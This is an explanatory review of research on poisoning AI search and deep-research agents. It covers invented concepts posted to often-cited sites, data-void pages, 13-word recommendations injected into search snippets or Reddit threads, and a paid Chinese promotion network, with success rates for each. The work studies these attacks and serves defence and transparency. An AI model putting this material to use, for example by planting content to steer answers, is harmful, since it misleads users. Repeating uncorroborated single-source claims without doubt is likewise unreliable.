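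The model's own knowledge affected both the search and the answer. ChatGPT included a brand in its searches 67 per cent of the time if the model would have recommended that brand without searching, and 11 per cent of the time otherwise. In 46 per cent of cases where ChatGPT mentioned a brand that the question had not named, no cited page supported the mention.

Retrieved pages had more influence on answers about subjects the model hardly knew. When ChatGPT cited a third-party page that named one of the little-known software vendors, the odds that its answer also named that vendor were about 40 times higher. For the large internet providers, the odds were only about four times higher. These figures are associations. They come from small, cheap models (GPT-5.4 nano in ChatGPT's case), so the consumer products may behave differently.

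### Posts about an invented concept

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when someone adds new pages to the web. In April 2026 the researchers posted 27 articles, nine on each of three topics, on public sites that AI search tools often cite. The topics were an invented engineering concept called the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented keyboard, and a real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers. Each article contained made-up details that the researchers could recognise in an answer.

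They then questioned ten AI search tools every day for a week. The last two columns of the table cover only the tools that cited a post, from the day each first cited one.

| Topic | Tools that cited a post | Answers citing a post | Answers repeating a made-up detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Debate about programmers | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |

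In *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, an article in the trade publication Search Engine Journal, Southern (2026) noted that the other topics mostly failed. That is true of this first test, but Liu and colleagues also tried ten more invented topics, including a snack shop, a television show and a theme park, with three posts on each. At least three tools picked up nine of the ten, and 32 per cent of all 2,100 answers cited a post. The exception was an invented storage box, whose name the tools seem to have misread or rewritten.

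Competition from other pages probably explains much of the contrast. Nobody else had written about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, so the local density around it was close to zero, whereas many people had already written about AI and junior programmers. The keyboard fits this explanation less well, because it was also invented. However, the researchers asked for comparisons and buying advice, which pages about real keyboards can provide. Liu and colleagues point out that the topic, the competition and the type of question all changed together, so the test cannot isolate one cause.

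The choice of site also mattered. For each of five obscure travel destinations, the researchers wrote two similar articles with conflicting details. They put one on a site that AI search tools often cite and the other on a site they rarely or never cite. The article on the often-cited site always appeared in answers first. On the other sites, it took at least 20 posts to get one into an answer. Forty posts on a self-hosted blog drew no citation within a week.

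This may be compatible with Chen and Koudas's finding that differences between websites accounted for only 13 per cent of the variation in citations. They analysed only pages with at least two citations. A site's standing may matter most for getting a page into the results at all, which their sample could not show.

Liu and colleagues removed all 27 false articles after 11 days, but several tools still cited some of them over the next four days.

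### Data voids

Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd introduced the term *data void* for a search on which little or no reliable material exists. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) summarises their account, which concerned ordinary search engines and described five kinds of void. One forms when news breaks. After a 2017 mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, people published false claims blaming left-wing groups before official information was available, and searches for the town's name returned those claims. The other four form around newly coined terms, terms most writers have abandoned, unusual names for familiar ideas, and loaded questions that reliable sources have never addressed.

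Guerra and colleagues tested such voids on live AI search. They invented 56 harmless false claims, such as an explanation of why small aircraft at an air show were all red, and published one page about each. After 25 days they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. The page's content or a link to it appeared in 31 per cent of the 504 answers, but the rate depended heavily on where the page was published.

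| Site hosting the page | Claims | Answers in which the page appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Established site that Google indexed automatically | 20 | 56% |
| New site, with pages submitted to Google by hand | 21 | 29% |
| New site left for search engines to discover | 15 | 0% |

The last row shows that a page can be the only one on its subject and still have no influence if the search engine has not indexed it, which is the clearest difference from the laboratory. Even on established sites, the pages were missing from 44 per cent of answers. Claims tied to recent news did best, and conspiracy theories did worst.

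The answers often included no warning that a claim rested on a single unknown page. Only 27 per cent of the answers that used a page's content expressed any doubt about it. The share was 41 per cent for sceptical questions and 16 per cent for neutral ones. Guerra and colleagues did not test subjects with plenty of reliable material, so their results cannot show how much protection competing pages would have given.

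### Short comments on popular pages

Someone who wants to influence an answer may not need to create a page if the search already returns one that anyone can edit or comment on. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, a paper by three Cornell Tech researchers, examines this route. The researchers gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three open agents that write research reports. Pages that users can write on, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles, made up 17 to 23 per cent of the URLs the agents retrieved.

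The researchers intercepted the search results and added a short recommendation before the agents received them, so they posted nothing on the live web. One recommendation promoted an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin. When the search returned the single result chosen for alteration, adding as few as 13 words to its snippet led 38 to 51 per cent of reports to mention the promoted name. When the agents received whole Reddit threads, in which the added text was at most 4 per cent of the words, the figure was 30 to 53 per cent.

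This influence didn't crowd out the other results, which stayed in the context. Adding a recommendation may also be easier than planting a wrong answer to a factual question, because a report can add one more restaurant to its list without rejecting the others. In a test with 460 questions about dietary supplements, altering one page led the agents to recommend a fake compound 10 per cent of the time.

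The researchers could not run the attack on OpenAI's or Google's research agents because those agents' searches run on the companies' own servers. But they found that 12.1 per cent of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research pointed to user-written pages.

### A paid network in China

Companies in China already sell this kind of influence. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026, the country's national consumer-rights broadcast showed a GEO service that, within days, got major AI assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best in its category.

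Tang and colleagues then mapped one such business by ordering two articles about a fictitious company from a vendor, identifying the accounts that published them, and searching for other accounts promoting the same clients. They examined 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms and classified 466,357 of their articles as promotional. On the video platform Bilibili, the typical account had nine followers, so its articles can hardly have been meant for human readers.

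Tang and colleagues put shoppers' questions to nine AI assistants. Accounts in the network had written 4.5 per cent of the cited pages that could still be retrieved. Counting copies and any page that named a client raised the share to 20 per cent, but some of those pages were genuine coverage. In a second set of questions, 52 per cent of answers named the network's client and 68 per cent named a leading rival.

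These figures don't show that the articles caused the mentions. The evidence is more specific for one bicycle brand, which the network had promoted as the king in a supposed hierarchy of "one king and four queens". Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, repeated that hierarchy in two of three runs, citing an article from the network in one of them. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as the king and attributed the brand's claim to commercial promotion.

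Publishing more articles did not seem to help. Among 14 clients, the number of articles about a client in the previous year had no clear relation to how often answers named it. The sample is small, but the result fits the argument that volume matters much less than competition for the particular question. The network also failed to hide a regulatory penalty against one client, a stock-advice company. Of 25 answers about the company's reliability, 19 mentioned the penalty.

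Liu and colleagues got a similar result when they paid a vendor 14 dollars to publicise a fictitious research technique. The vendor published 13 posts within half an hour, and an hour later ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, cited one of them and repeated its details. Because this was a single purchase on a subject with no competing pages, it shows that the tactic can work but not that it typically does.

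### Falsehoods that already have rebuttals

The results look different for well-known falsehoods. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested AI chatbots and search engines on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reported in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

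This is good evidence against the idea that anyone who publishes enough false material can control what chatbots tell users. It doesn't contradict the experiments with invented concepts, because journalists and fact-checkers had probably already answered many of the state falsehoods. A search could return their articles, which might also have been in the model's training data. The AI summaries also rely on a language model, so having a model read the results cannot by itself explain why the chatbots did well.

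Guerra and colleagues cite similar earlier findings by Maxim Alyukov and others, who attributed chatbots' references to Kremlin-linked sites to gaps in the available information rather than to a large volume of planted material.

Accurate pages benefit from the same mechanism. A small firm with a useful product, or a health service correcting a rumour, can reach readers through one page that answers their question directly. Chen and Koudas advise honest publishers to write titles and paragraphs that answer the questions people ask. For a correction, that probably means using the rumour's own terms, such as a forum's invented name for a supposed back-pain cure. The page would also need to appear soon after the rumour, on a site that search engines index quickly.

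### What outsiders cannot observe

Researchers outside the companies can record a question, the answer and its links. ChatGPT's interface also shows its searches and the pages they returned, but Gemini's gives no ranked list, and Chen and Koudas could not replay Perplexity's searches. Outsiders can't see how an engine scored pages, which pages it considered and rejected, or which passages the model read. They also lack records of what real users ask, so they have to write their own questions. The studies can therefore show that planted pages reach live answers, but not how often this happens to ordinary users.

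Some companies release a little of this information. Microsoft's Bing gives website owners a report on searches where AI answers cite their pages, and the report now also lists searches where the answers cite only other sites (Southern, 2026, *Bing Webmaster Tools Sorts AI Search Queries Into Topics*). An honest publisher can use this to find questions it has not answered, but each owner gets a report only on its own site.

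A random sample of real questions, with personal details removed, would be far more useful. For each question, the company would need to supply the rewritten searches, the ranked candidates with their scores, the passages given to the model and the final answer. Researchers could then count how many questions have only a few relevant pages, and how often a single source or a group of linked accounts supplies most of the passages.

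The company could measure influence by generating each answer again with those pages replaced by the next-ranked ones. If the answers rarely changed, crowding out would matter little even where it occurs. If they changed mainly for questions with few competing pages, companies would know where to add warnings, and publishers would know which questions most need a reliable answer.
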